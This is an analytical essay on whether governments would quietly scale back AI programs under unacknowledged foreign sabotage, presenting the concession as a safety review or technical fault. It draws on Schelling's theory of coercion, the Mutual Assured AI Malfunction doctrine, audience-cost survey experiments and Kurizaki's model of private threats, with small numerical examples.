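# Face-saving compliance with unacknowledged coercion against AI programs

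## What it means to comply with coercion that nobody has acknowledged

In international politics, coercion is the use of threats or limited harm to change another government's decisions. In the best-known cases, one state made a public demand and onlookers could see whether the other gave way. Governments also coerce each other in ways that neither side admits. One government damages another's laboratories, factories or computer networks and denies it. The target works out who was responsible, says nothing, and then changes its policy, presenting the reasons as its own.

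AI programs are a plausible target for this kind of pressure. The most advanced systems come from a few very large data centres, and several writers on security expect rival states to sabotage each other's projects if one seems close to a decisive lead. A government under such pressure might scale back its program and attribute the change to safety, cost or a technical fault. Its leaders would then have complied without anyone seeing it, which may be the only way some leaders would comply. The drawback is that hardly anyone checks whether an unannounced concession lasts.

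### Coercion, compellence and covert sabotage

Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020) ranks the study of coercion among the most fully developed bodies of theory in the social sciences. Much of its vocabulary comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who separated coercion from brute force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Brute force takes or destroys a thing, and its success depends only on whether the attacker is strong enough. Coercion works on the victim's wants and fears to make him hand the thing over. The victim has to know what the coercer wants and believe that the pain will stop if he complies. Meeting the demand must also be less bad for him than the pain, or he has no reason to do it.

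In *The Art of Commitment*, the chapter that follows, Schelling coined the word compellence for pressure meant to make an opponent stop or undo something he is already doing. Deterrence keeps him from starting. A deterrer can draw a line and wait. A compeller has to move first, and usually has to keep up the punishment until the other side acts. He also has to say by when, and how far back. "Do not begin fully automated AI research" is a deterrent demand. "Shrink the program you are running" is a compellent one, and it invites the question of how small. Assurances are harder to give as well, since a target that retreats one mile cannot be sure that a demand for a second mile will not follow. (Call the state that applies the pressure the coercer, and the state whose AI program is under pressure the target.)

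Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025), in *Sand in the gears*, define sabotage as the weaponization of friction to degrade the performance of systems from within. Friction is the ordinary trouble of any organisation, such as machines that break, suppliers who deliver late and colleagues who do not trust each other, and the saboteur adds to it. The three scholars also distinguish clandestine operations, which the adversary does not notice, from covert ones, in which he may see the damage but cannot establish who did it. Sabotage normally combines the two, because the saboteur must get in unnoticed and then cause a visible effect without being identified. Covert sabotage is deliberate damage to a program by a state that conceals or denies its part in it.

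A government can know who sabotaged it without either side acknowledging the act. United States law defines covert action by the intention that the government's role "will not be apparent or acknowledged publicly", and a government can stay silent long after the victim has identified it. The victim can stay silent too. According to Rovner and colleagues, silence gives the victim time to rebuild defences without alerting the saboteur and to study the saboteur's methods, while a public accusation puts pressure on leaders to retaliate when they would rather not. Coercion is unacknowledged when both governments stay silent but the target's leaders understand the damage as pressure.

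A leader loses face when he is seen to give in. The capitulation cost is the support, standing or office he loses as a result, not counting the value of whatever he surrenders. A leader might be willing to accept a smaller AI program but still refuse to be seen to shrink it on a rival's orders.

Whether leaders can comply without losing face depends on who knows they were coerced. Leaders must know about the pressure in order to yield to it. Their security elite, meaning the intelligence chiefs, senior officers and ministers who read the same reports, will usually know too, and they can leak, resign or conspire. The public may know nothing, or may have heard rumours. Third states may know more than the public does, including allies whose intelligence services watch the same data centres. AI adds another group, engineers at private companies, who would see the failures first. Hiding the cause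 from voters does little for a leader who fears generals more, if it is already common gossip in the defence ministry.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The idea that states would sabotage each other's AI projects comes mainly from "Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety founder Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

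Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the reasoning in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. A state with sole access to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, might develop new weapons fast enough to dominate every rival and perhaps to undermine nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not trust a promise that it would hold back. The most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human researchers. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act. Rivals would also have the means, because the data centres are too large and too hot to hide easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

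The threatened responses form a ladder that rises from espionage through covert sabotage and overt cyberattacks to kinetic attacks, which are physical strikes on data centres or their power supply. According to *Refining MAIM*, a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the top of the ladder extends to hostilities against assets unrelated to AI. This order gives the target a chance to back down before the damage grows and lets the attacker test whether milder measures work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an academic critique of the AI race, notes that the proposal treats kinetic attack as a last resort, and warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would remain. Unacknowledged coercion belongs to the lower rungs, because a government can deny corrupting a training run much more easily than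 it can deny a missile strike.

"Superintelligence Strategy" also calls for each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know of it, each knows that the other knows, and so on. This is meant to keep either side from mistaking an attack for the start of a general war. Such common knowledge is compatible with a leader's need to save face only if it is largely confined to governments. Both governments can understand the doctrine even if nobody claims responsibility for individual acts of sabotage. But a widely published doctrine gives journalists and opposition politicians reason to suspect sabotage when a government suddenly loses interest in its largest AI project.

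MAIM is mostly a theory of deterrence. It becomes compellence once a program has passed the point its rivals will tolerate, and the target's government must then decide whether to give way and how to explain it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, addresses the explanation in one sentence. The essay assumes the United States leads in AI and breaks MAIM into three claims: China expects American superintelligence to disempower it, China therefore attacks American AI development, and the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney notes an objection to the third claim, that "submitting" might look weak, letting hawks win the argument in Washington. He replies that acquiescing "may not be framed as such", for instance if the United States attributes its restraint to its own safety worries.

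He does not develop the point further, and he cautions that he does not endorse every reason he lists. He gives the third claim about a 60 per cent chance of being true if the first two are, and puts the chance that the whole dynamic slows AI development by at least six months at about 25 per cent. Both figures cover backing down openly or otherwise, so neither measures how much the safety framing would help.

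### Hiding the cause and hiding the concession

In Delaney's example, everyone can see that the United States has stopped racing, but the stated reason is false, or at least incomplete. A government could also conceal the stop itself, which carries different risks. The table gives an invented example for each of the four combinations of disclosing or concealing the stop and the real reason for it.

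| | Concession open | Concession hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Cause open | The coercer publicly threatens to disable a data centre. The target's president announces on television that training there will stop and that the threat is the reason. | The coercer makes the same public threat. The president vows never to bow to it, then quietly ends the training and lets only the coercer know. |
| Cause hidden | Training runs keep failing, and intelligence officers trace the failures to the coercer. The president announces an eighteen-month pause for a safety review and mentions no foreign state. | The same failures occur. The president cancels the next training run in secret while the published schedule, the budget and the speeches stay as they were. |

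The lower left cell, where the cause is hidden and the concession is visible, is the plainest form of face-saving compliance. The safety review is a cover explanation, an innocent reason given for a concession made under pressure. It need not be a lie, because the president may have real worries about safety. In that case the sabotage only tips a decision that was already close, and the explanation is easier to give and harder to disprove.

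In the right-hand column, the target's public doesn't see a retreat, so the target has nothing to explain and seems even less likely to lose face. But the target now has to convince the coercer that it has retreated while hiding this from everyone else, and other states that might have slowed down in return don't know there is a slowdown to match.

### A private threat, and mere delay

The private threat is one of two kinds of pressure that are easily confused with unacknowledged sabotage. For example, an ambassador might privately tell the target's foreign minister that a certain data centre must close by June. The target knows what is being demanded and by whom, and there is no damage to explain until somebody carries out the threat. Sabotage, by contrast, leaves broken equipment that engineers can examine, but it may come with no message, so the target has to infer the demand from what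 broke and when. A coercer can combine the two by sabotaging first and explaining privately afterwards, which makes the demand clear to the target without revealing it to the public.

The other is delay by brute force. If malicious code ruins a training run and the engineers blame a software fault, the program has lost time, but nobody has yielded. Schelling observed that coercion and brute force often differ in intent rather than instrument, so the same malicious code can serve either purpose. Rovner and colleagues consider sabotage closer to brute force because it reduces the target's capability without changing its behaviour. Their main nuclear example is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Iran's total production of enriched uranium rose during the attack.

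The distinction matters for judging success, because six lost months after a string of attacks could mean that leaders chose to slow down or only that repairs took that long. Delaney counts his second claim as true if Chinese attacks delay American development by half a year, even if nobody in Washington decides to give way. A delay caused only by repairs requires no face-saving, because leaders have made no choice they need to explain, and it ends when the repairs do unless the attacks continue.

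### The argument in five premises

The case for face-saving compliance runs as follows.

1. Leaders who visibly yield to a foreign power lose support.
2. When neither government acknowledges the pressure, audiences cannot be sure that there was any duress.
3. The target's leaders themselves know who is acting and what would end it.
4. Some leaders therefore yield who would otherwise have refused.
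5. The concession lasts long enough to matter.

The first two premises concern what onlookers see, and the third concerns what the leaders know. The fourth is a conclusion about behaviour, and it is of little use to the coercer without the fifth. The second and third are hard to satisfy together, because a small attack that passes for an accident best satisfies the second but is also the most likely to fail the third.

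The first premise is intuitive but needs evidence. Schelling thought Chinese pressure on the island of Quemoy made an American withdrawal look like "retreat under duress". In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect the same problem with AI. They write that opponents could portray negotiating under a threat of sabotage as weak and as giving in to blackmail, which might block a settlement that was in the American interest. They add that anti-war feeling could instead push the country towards a settlement it should refuse. In that case, yielding would do a leader little harm, and there would be less face to save.

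The difficulty of attribution supports the second premise. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and operational signature, which would make denial easier. Rovner and colleagues find that foreign sabotage is generally hard to distinguish from internal dysfunction, and one of their cases shows that dysfunction can also be blamed on sabotage. After an Indian train derailed in 2016 and killed 151 people, the prime minister spoke of a conspiracy directed from Pakistan, but forensic reports ruled out explosives as the cause of the fractured track. A leader with a failing program may prefer to claim sabotage, whether or not it occurred, because a foreign enemy is a better excuse than incompetence. The face-saving argument depends on leaders instead accepting some blame for delay or excessive caution to avoid blame for surrender.

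Covert sabotage is weakest as coercion on the third premise. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM does not depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage can deter whether or not anyone can trace it. That is fair for deterrence. It can even hold for compellence if every possible attacker objects to the same thing, because the target can then end its recursion without knowing which of them wrecked its servers. But an anonymous attacker cannot promise to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that the target would learn from early attacks that it had crossed a line. That requires the target to read the attack correctly, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that governments yet share the understanding needed to do so. Rovner and colleagues recount a misreading from the American War of Independence, when a petty criminal set about sabotaging British naval shipyards under the delusion that the American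 envoy in Paris fully backed him, and panicked officers took him for a large and well-directed gang.

A little algebra shows what the fourth premise requires. Let $V$ be the value of what the target gives up and $K$ the capitulation cost of yielding in full view. Let $p$ be the chance that the audiences who matter conclude anyway that the leaders yielded under duress, and suppose, generously, that being found out costs no more than yielding openly. Finally, let $D_o$ and $D_c$ be the damage that the leaders expect to avoid by complying with open and with covert pressure. They yield to open pressure if $D_o > V + K$, and to covert pressure if $D_c > V + pK$. Going covert can therefore turn a refusal into compliance only if

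$$(1 - p)K > D_o - D_c.$$

Covert pressure can work where open pressure fails only if the face saved is worth more than the pressure lost by staying covert. For example, if $V = 4$, $K = 5$, $D_o = 8$ and $D_c = 6$, the leaders refuse open pressure, because refusing costs 8 and yielding costs $V + K = 9$. If $p$ is 0.2, they yield to covert pressure, because refusing costs 6 and yielding costs $V + pK = 5$. If $p$ rises to 0.5, yielding costs 6.5 and they refuse covert pressure too.

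Two objections can be put in these terms. Rovner and colleagues argue that an operation small enough to deny is too small to change a government's course, and that this is the likely reason suspected Russian sabotage in Europe has not reduced Western support for Ukraine. In the notation, $D_c$ is low. Small harms can add up, though. Schelling pointed out that landlords rarely throw tenants out by force, because turning off the water and electricity works as well, though more slowly, and the tenant leaves "voluntarily". Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that halting a program is about as bad for a state as losing it to sabotage. If so, $V$ is as large as $D_c$ and no amount of saved face will produce a concession. This objection is strong against a demand for a complete halt, but much weaker against a demand to give up only one line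 of work, such as the recursion.

For the fifth premise, how long is long enough depends on what the coercer wants the time for. Delaney's threshold is six months. Hendrycks and Khoja hope to hold off a destabilising race "for some years", until states can verify each other's restraint. A concession might meet Delaney's threshold but fall short of what Hendrycks and Khoja want.

### Cheap to make, cheap to undo

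The main objection to the whole argument is that concealment also makes it easier for the target to resume the work it gave up, openly or in secret. A leader who has signed a public agreement has to break it in public, but one who paused for a safety review can announce that the review went well. A leader who cancelled a training run in secret can restart it in secret, with no statement to retract and no audience that knows there was a promise.

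Writers on MAIM already worry about secret projects, even without the complication of face-saving. Delaney says that if the United States expected to back down in the end, its best strategy might be not to race "visibly", and he regards a secret breakout as the chief danger to any lasting standoff. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that the threat of sabotage alone might be enough to keep AI progress slow, but that this would be stable only while states can see a great deal of each other's projects. A cover explanation does not provide that visibility. If a data centre appears idle and the stated reason is "safety", the coercer still has to judge whether the work has stopped or moved. If it mistakenly keeps sabotaging a target that has complied, it destroys the assurance that made complying worthwhile.

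## Why yielding to open pressure costs a leader more

Schelling thought that giving in to a compellent threat was more humiliating than heeding a deterrent one, because the target has to act just after a foreign power has told it to. China could stay away from Quemoy without admitting that American threats were the reason, and nobody could be sure that they were. In 1962, the Soviet Union could hardly claim that it had been about to remove its missiles from Cuba anyway.

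One of his examples was the American naval base at Guantanamo Bay in Cuba, where Fidel Castro had turned off the water. If the United States had then left, everyone would have seen it as a retreat. If an earthquake or a change in the weather had dried up the supply instead, and tankers had proved too expensive, the Americans might have left without seeming to submit to Castro, even though they would have lost the same base.

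The United States faced the same problem over Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast that Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists held with American support. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles used to say that the United States had no vital interest in the island but could not let itself be forced to evacuate it. Schelling guessed that if an earthquake had sunk Quemoy in the late 1950s, nearly all Americans would have felt relief, Dulles and the president among them. A leader who blames a technical fault for the end of an AI project is likewise claiming that an accident ended it, though outsiders may be unable to confirm the fault independently, as they could an earthquake.

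### Pressure that raises its own price

Schelling argued that bombing North Vietnam in itself changed the meaning of any step its government might take to comply. The bombing could make Hanoi keener to cut its support for the Vietcong, the insurgents in the South, but also make doing so more damaging to Hanoi. He warned that a compellent threat defeats itself when the coercer cannot avoid this effect.

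The previous section treated the capitulation cost $K$ as fixed, with leaders yielding to open pressure if the damage they avoid, $D_o$, exceeds $V + K$. Schelling's argument implies that $K$ grows with the pressure. Suppose that $K = K_0 + cD_o$, where $K_0$ is the face lost by yielding to the mildest open demand and $c$ is the extra face lost for each extra unit of threatened damage. Leaders then yield only if

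$$(1 - c)D_o > V + K_0.$$

With $V = 4$, $K_0 = 1$ and $c = 0.5$, a threat of 8 carries a capitulation cost of 5 and fails, as in the earlier example. To succeed, the coercer has to threaten more than 10. If $c$ is 1 or more, no open threat works. If the pressure is covert and the leaders expect to bear the capitulation cost only with probability $p = 0.2$, the threat needed falls from 10 to about 4.7. So if Schelling was right, concealment spares the target a fixed embarrassment and also makes resistance grow less as the threat increases.

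Some coercers want the target to be embarrassed. Schelling thought that President Kennedy wanted conspicuous compliance over Cuba, to show the Soviet Union that testing American patience was risky. A state that sabotages an AI program partly to warn other states would have the same motive, and it could not let the target comply quietly without losing the warning.

### Vague demands and arguable compliance

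Schelling defended vague demands when discussing Vietnam, where Washington mostly wanted results. After the bombing began in early 1965, the American press criticised President Johnson for failing to spell out his aims. Schelling replied that vague demands, though hard to understand, "can be less embarrassing to comply with". If every European journalist had known exactly what Johnson wanted and could have recognised it when it happened, North Vietnam could have complied only in public. If the demand had been private or left to inference, Hanoi might have hidden the action or disguised the motive. These are the hidden concession and the hidden cause, though Schelling mentioned them together and did not ask whether one was safer.

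The coercer, however, may not know whether the target has complied. In the Cuban case, Washington knew what it wanted, how fast the Soviet Union could deliver it and roughly how to check. In Vietnam, it may not have known which kinds of northern help mattered most, or how far, if at all, Hanoi controlled the Vietcong, so it may have been demanding a result and leaving Hanoi to decide how to achieve it. Schelling compared this to telling a recipient of foreign aid to eliminate corruption. The country may try and fail, or succeed by luck without trying, so compliance is "usually arguable and often visible only in retrospect".

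It is hard to verify compliance with a demand like "Slow your AI program down." If a year passes without a new leading model, the target may have complied, had trouble with its chips, or decided not to release what it built. If the demand is specific, such as "Switch off this cluster of machines," a satellite might confirm compliance, but a journalist could confirm it too.

A coercer who states no demand can still make it somewhat clear by the choice of target. Schelling noted that if the Soviet Union harassed aircraft in the air corridor to Berlin, airlines could infer that their polar routes were not at issue. Similarly, a saboteur who ruined only the runs in which AI systems do AI research, and left commercial services alone, would convey both a demand and its limits. But the leaders would learn of the message from the engineers who had to explain the pattern, and those engineers might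 tell others.

### Audience costs and capitulation costs

Political scientists usually call the penalty for backing down "audience costs", which James Fearon introduced in a 1994 article on how crises escalate. In his model, a leader who threatens in public and then retreats loses support at home. This risk helps the leader because it discourages bluffing and so makes public threats more credible. Fearon suggested that democracies could generate audience costs more easily than dictatorships.

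This cost comes from breaking one's own word, whereas a leader can incur a capitulation cost without having promised anything. If a target's president vows never to yield and then yields, he incurs both. If he says nothing about the sabotage, he at least avoids the cost of breaking his word.

There is some evidence that silence helps. Governments often denounce foreign actions as provocations, perhaps hoping to rally the public. Dafoe, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes*, drew on two survey experiments and a quasi-experiment to argue that leaders who do this face more disapproval if they then fail to act tough. This held whether the provocation was hypothetical, remembered, exaggerated or real. A leadership that publicly accuses a rival of wrecking its data centre would therefore face more disapproval if it then backed down, so it has a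 reason to keep quiet even before it decides whether to yield.

The choice of comparison also matters. In the standard experiment on audience costs, which Michael Tomz published in 2007, some respondents read about a president who stayed out of a foreign conflict and others about one who threatened to intervene and then stayed out. The difference in approval measures how much support the president loses by making an empty threat. To measure a capitulation cost, a researcher would need to hold the concession constant and vary only whether a foreign power forced it. Comparing retreat with victory, or with never having had a crisis, would measure a different effect.

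### The same retreat for different reasons

The closest thing to that test is a survey experiment from China. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, presented Chinese respondents in 2015 with a hypothetical conflict between China and Japan in which China's leader made concessions. They measured approval of the concession as a baseline and then tested five ways in which the leader might present it. He could:

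- promise economic sanctions in place of force;
- invoke China's identity as a peaceful nation;
- cite the cost of conflict to China's development;
- accept mediation by the United Nations; or
- back down in the face of American military threats.

The first four raised approval above the baseline. The American threat pushed approval below it, and the drop was sharpest among nationalists and hawks.

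Since the leader backs down in every version, the respondents who disliked the last one were objecting to the reason, which is close to the first premise. Respondents became more forgiving when the leader used the development argument, that a conflict would cost China too much. An American military threat is also a way of making a conflict cost China too much, so they seem to have accepted the expense as a reason to back down but resented a foreigner imposing it. Quek and Johnston concluded that if public opinion does constrain Chinese leaders, an American strategy of imposing costs might leave them less room to back down.

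Respondents in the experiment read which reason applied and had no cause to suspect another. A real public that hears about development costs while American warships are nearby may suspect that the warships were the reason. The experiment supports the view that an innocent reason is worth having, but it doesn't show how much that reason helps when the public is suspicious.

Not all threats provoke a backlash. *Untying Hands* (Quek, 2022) examines how an opponent can make it easier for a state to back down from a firm public stand. It found experimentally that a counterthreat could reduce public disapproval of backing down, as could reassurance or an appeal to norms. One plausible explanation for the difference is that a leader who has started a confrontation can cite a counterthreat as a good reason to stop, whereas in the 2015 scenario the threat came from the United States, an outside power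 in the dispute with Japan. If so, yielding to a rival in the AI race that is visibly at risk might be less humiliating than yielding to a bystander, though no one seems to have tested this for AI.

### Audiences abroad and boasting winners

*Managing the Costs of Backing Down* (Kohama, Quek and Tago, 2024) reports a survey experiment in Japan based on an ongoing dispute with China. The strategies that reduced the political damage to a leader at home also reduced the damage that the domestic public thought the country's reputation had suffered. They generally did nothing for its reputation abroad. A cover explanation might likewise protect a leader at home without changing what foreign governments conclude. That would be of little help to a government whose main worry is that rivals will make another demand.

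In *Win-Win Deescalation* (2024), Quek and John Koo tested whether China's government could retreat during the trade war with the United States and present the retreat as a win. Some ways of presenting it reduced public disapproval. But when the United States also claimed a win, it could spoil the Chinese government's effort, even if the United States was the one backing down. The coercer's discretion therefore matters too. If a president compels a rival to shrink its AI program and then hints at this in a campaign speech, the rival loses the face he had allowed it to save. He has an obvious temptation to do so, since voters will otherwise give him no credit for the success.

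### Economic pressure

Territory may be a poor guide to AI policy, because people treat land as sacred in a way that they don't treat data centres. Experiments on economic policy are a closer match. For years American officials pressed China over its exchange rate, which they thought China held down to help its exporters. Gueorguiev, McDowell and Steinberg (2020), in *The Impact of Economic Coercion on Public Opinion*, examined how such pressure affects public support in the targeted country for changing the policy. They considered, among other mechanisms, that a threat might change people's interests or activate their national identity. They concluded that economic coercion can reduce support for policy change. So even a non-military threat can turn people against a change that some of them might otherwise have accepted on its merits.

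In the case of a safety pause, many people in the target state might favour slower AI development for their own reasons, and open pressure from a rival risks associating their cause with the rival. If the pressure is hidden, they remain free to call for a slowdown, and the leadership can appear to be responding to them.

Steinberg and Tan (2022), in *Public Responses To Foreign Protectionism*, found a similar reaction in the trade war. American protectionism reduced support for trade among Chinese citizens, and parallel experiments on technology cooperation and a survey experiment in Argentina gave the same result. The reaction was partly a wish to retaliate against the United States and partly a broader turn against trade in general. If openly acknowledged sabotage had that effect, it could turn the target's public against AI agreements with anyone, including the verification deals that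 some writers hope will eventually replace the threat of sabotage.

### Provocation and a plane lost in a storm

The experiments described so far concern approval of a policy or a leader, but Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, asked whether suffering harm makes people more willing to fight. They gave an online sample of American citizens scenarios about a confrontation between American and Chinese military aircraft over the East China Sea. In the control version, 40 per cent were willing to use military force to back up American claims, compared with 64 per cent of those who read about an attack on the American military. The second group also tolerated greater economic losses, more military casualties and a higher risk of war.

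An attack might raise resolve simply by showing that the attacker is dangerous. To separate this effect from wounded honour, the researchers wrote a second scenario in which aircraft flew dangerously close together and, by chance, either narrowly missed each other or collided, killing the American pilot. Respondents in the two groups had similar beliefs about China's military strength and intentions, so the collision had taught them little about China. Those who read about the death still preferred more escalation ($p = 0.002$) and were willing to bear higher economic costs ($p = 0.044$).

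In a third scenario, the pilot died on a routine patrol when his plane crashed in a storm. Resolve did not rise on any of the four measures. The country had lost a pilot in pursuit of the same foreign policy, but nobody had been trying to coerce it.

The storm case suggests that if covert sabotage makes a training run fail and the public blames bad software, leaders should be able to scale back because the public sees no provocation. But the collision was also an accident, and it still hardened public resolve because it happened during a confrontation. A data centre fire in the middle of an AI race may remind the public more of the collision than of the storm, even if nobody can prove arson. The target's leaders would then still face public anger, even though deniability protected the saboteur from blame.

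The respondents ranked avoiding a conflict that could kill people highest, above punishing China. But the attack and the collision led them to give that risk less weight, and to give more weight to punishing China and honouring the dead pilot. Dafoe and his co-authors think it plausible that provocation is an important source of the harm leaders suffer when they back down. They add that it could help explain why coercers often make their demands privately first, a practice that Shuhei Kurizaki has modelled and the next section examines.

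### Whether leaders really pay

Historians and political scientists who have looked for audience costs in the historical record have mostly found little. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined crises since 1945 for their 2011 article *The Cost of Empty Threats* and found hardly any in which audience costs worked as the theory requires. In 2012, Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found little evidence that audience costs had been crucial in any of them. If leaders seldom suffer for retreating, they have little to gain from saving face.

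Both studies are about empty threats, however, and one of Snyder and Borghard's explanations supports the first premise. They argued that leaders avoid clear commitments, and that the public cares more about a policy's substance than about the leader's consistency. But they also argued that the public cares about national honour and a reputation for resolve whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat. If they are right, a president probably doesn't suffer much for breaking his word but would still suffer for submitting.

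The historical record is also hard to interpret because, as Kenneth Schultz pointed out in 2001, leaders who expect heavy punishment for backing down try to avoid situations where they would have to. The retreats that do happen therefore tend to be ones that bring little punishment. Likewise, a count of leaders thrown out for giving in to foreign threats misses those who refused because they expected to be thrown out.

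Surveys avoid this problem because the researcher decides who backs down, but respondents can disapprove of an imaginary leader without consequence, and they don't have to weigh the retreat against jobs or taxes, as they would at an election. They also hear only the researcher's version, with no ministers or television presenters to make the retreat look better. *To War or Not to War* (2025), a study of backing down in Japan, adds that most of the evidence has come from American respondents, who may have no direct connection to the disputes they are asked about. The experiments from China and Japan partly address this, but none of them follows a leader to see whether he loses office.

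Recent trade disputes suggest that leaders can gain support by resisting open pressure. In July 2025 Donald Trump threatened a 50 per cent tariff on Brazilian exports over the prosecution of Jair Bolsonaro, the former president, and support for President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva rose quickly. The China Leadership Monitor, an online journal on Chinese politics, suggests that similar nationalism may be raising short-term support for China's leader, and judges that China came through the first round of the new trade war with real economic losses but perceived political gains. Nobody observed what would have happened to Lula had he given way. Yet a leader who yields gives up the reward for resisting as well as suffering any punishment for yielding, and he will count both. The gains may also fade as the economic damage spreads, which would make the first weeks of a public confrontation the worst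 time to expect a concession.

There is decent evidence that people think less of a concession when a foreign rival has forced it, but weak evidence about how much this hurts a leader in practice. The premise needs only a modest harm to the leader if what is given up is also of modest value. If the demand is to surrender a whole AI program, losing face may matter little by comparison.

### Leaders who do not face voters

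Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that most autocrats depend on other members of the elite, who can punish a leader for backing down much as voters can. Early work on audience costs had assumed that dictators could retreat more safely because they had no election to lose. In Weeks's account, elites can punish a leader if they disapprove of his retreat and are able and willing to coordinate against him. His threats gain credibility from this only if foreign governments can see that it could happen. In her data, democracies had no significant advantage over most kinds of autocracy. The exceptions were mainly regimes in which one man had made such coordination too dangerous.

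Concealment may do little to help an autocrat save face. An elite that could punish him for capitulating probably knows about the sabotage already. If nobody can punish him, concealment is easy but gains him little. If Xi Jinping has become so secure that no group in the Communist Party could coordinate against him, he might yield openly or refuse openly with much the same domestic result.

Schelling argued that coercing a government may require a shift of power inside it, because the people in charge can be too committed to a policy to abandon it and may have everything to lose by yielding. He thought that Japan surrendered in 1945 as much because influence moved within the government as because individuals changed their minds. In an AI program, a minister who promised the world's largest data centre may have something to lose by yielding that his successor does not. A reshuffle that replaced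 him might then help the coercer more than another ruined training run, and the government could explain it without mentioning a foreign power.

Weiss and Dafoe (2019) ran two survey experiments in China for *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, one with a hypothetical crisis and one that reminded respondents of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force. But they approved of bluster, meaning vague threats that came to nothing, and were more forgiving when officials justified restraint as patience that would pay off later. An authoritarian government can therefore lose public approval by breaking a threat, but it has several easy ways to limit the damage.

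Much of what American and Chinese leaders have said about the AI race resembles bluster more than commitment. Vice-President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and that July the White House titled its AI Action Plan *Winning the Race*. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should become self-reliant in AI, though he also called for systems to give early warning of its risks. Neither government promised in these statements to build a program of a particular size by a particular date, so a slowdown would break no explicit pledge. A leader who slowed down would lose face mostly by being seen to obey a rival. Xi could justify a slowdown by quoting his own remarks on the risks, while an American president who cited safety would have to explain the change from Vance's position.

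## When a secret threat can succeed where an open one fails

Governments send many of their warnings privately, and some of them work, although many theorists of audience costs assume that leaders must threaten in public to be believed. They reason that a leader who threatens in private can drop the threat without political consequences at home. Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, set out to explain when and why private threats work. His answer is the best theoretical support for the fourth premise, that some leaders yield to hidden pressure who would have refused open pressure. He also assumes the third premise, that the leaders know who is threatening them and what would end the threat.

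### A game with two audiences

Kurizaki's model is a game between two governments in a dispute. One can leave matters alone, threaten the other in public or threaten it in private. The threatened government either concedes or resists. If it resists, the sender has to carry out the threat or back down. The threatened government cannot be sure which will happen, because the threat may be a bluff.

Each government also has a domestic audience. After a public threat, the sender's audience would punish it for backing down, which discourages bluffing and makes the threat credible. But the receiver's audience has heard the threat too and will punish a concession. After a private threat, neither audience knows about it. The sender can back down with little political damage, which attracts bluffers and makes the threat less credible. But the receiver needs less persuading, because it can also concede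 with little political damage.

Kurizaki found that these effects can cancel out. In equilibrium, where neither government would gain by changing its strategy alone, a private threat of limited credibility can compel as effectively as a fully credible public one. He grants that secrecy conveys resolve poorly, but it works because it protects leaders who give in rather than risk an unnecessary war.

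### How believable the threat has to be

The earlier algebra treated the damage that leaders avoid by complying as a single quantity. Kurizaki's argument depends on how likely they think the damage is, so it helps to split that quantity into $P$, the chance that more harm will follow a refusal, and $L$, the size of the harm. With $V$ as the value of what the target gives up and $K$ as the capitulation cost, the target yields to an open threat if

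$$V + K < P \times L.$$

The numbers here are illustrative and do not come from Kurizaki. Let $V = 10$, $K = 8$ and $L = 30$. Yielding openly costs 18, so the leaders yield only if they put $P$ above 0.6. If the threat is hidden and they see a 25 per cent chance of exposure, the expected capitulation cost falls from 8 to 2. Yielding then costs 12, and $P$ needs to exceed only 0.4. Leaders who saw a 50 per cent chance of further harm would therefore refuse the open threat but yield to the hidden one.

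Like the earlier algebra, this leaves out the scandal that would probably follow if a cover-up were exposed. If the scandal costs another 8, a 25 per cent chance of exposure adds 4 to the cost of yielding, and $P$ has to exceed about 0.47. If the chance of exposure reaches 50 per cent, the expected cost of being discovered is 8, the same as for an open surrender, and the leaders gain nothing by hiding it.

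Secrecy can also lose the coercer a concession that it could have won with an open threat. Suppose an open threat would lead the leaders to put $P$ at 0.7, but the coercer's denials leave them thinking it just as likely that the damage was accidental. They then put $P$ at 0.35. The open threat succeeds because 0.7 is above 0.6. The hidden one fails even without a scandal, because 0.35 is below 0.4. In this example, a hidden threat can be up to a third less believable than an open one and still do as well. If exposure would bring the scandal, that margin shrinks to a little over a fifth.

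The size of the demand matters too. If $V$ is between 22 and 28 and the other numbers stay the same, no open threat works, even if the leaders are certain that the coercer will carry it out, because they would lose at least 30 by yielding. A hidden threat can still work, but only if they are fairly sure that the coercer will carry it out. At $V = 25$, their estimate of $P$ has to be above 0.9. Once $V$ reaches 28, neither kind of threat works, which is consistent with the RAND objection to demanding a complete halt.

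### What stops everyone from bluffing

If governments risked nothing by making private threats, every government with a grievance might make one, and nobody would believe any of them. Suppose only three of ten governments in the coercer's position would really do further harm. If all ten send private threats, a target should put $P$ at 0.3 and refuse. If only the three serious governments and four of the bluffers send them, $P$ is three in seven, or about 0.43, which is just high enough for the target to comply in the example above. For private threats to work in this case, something has to deter the other three bluffers from making them.

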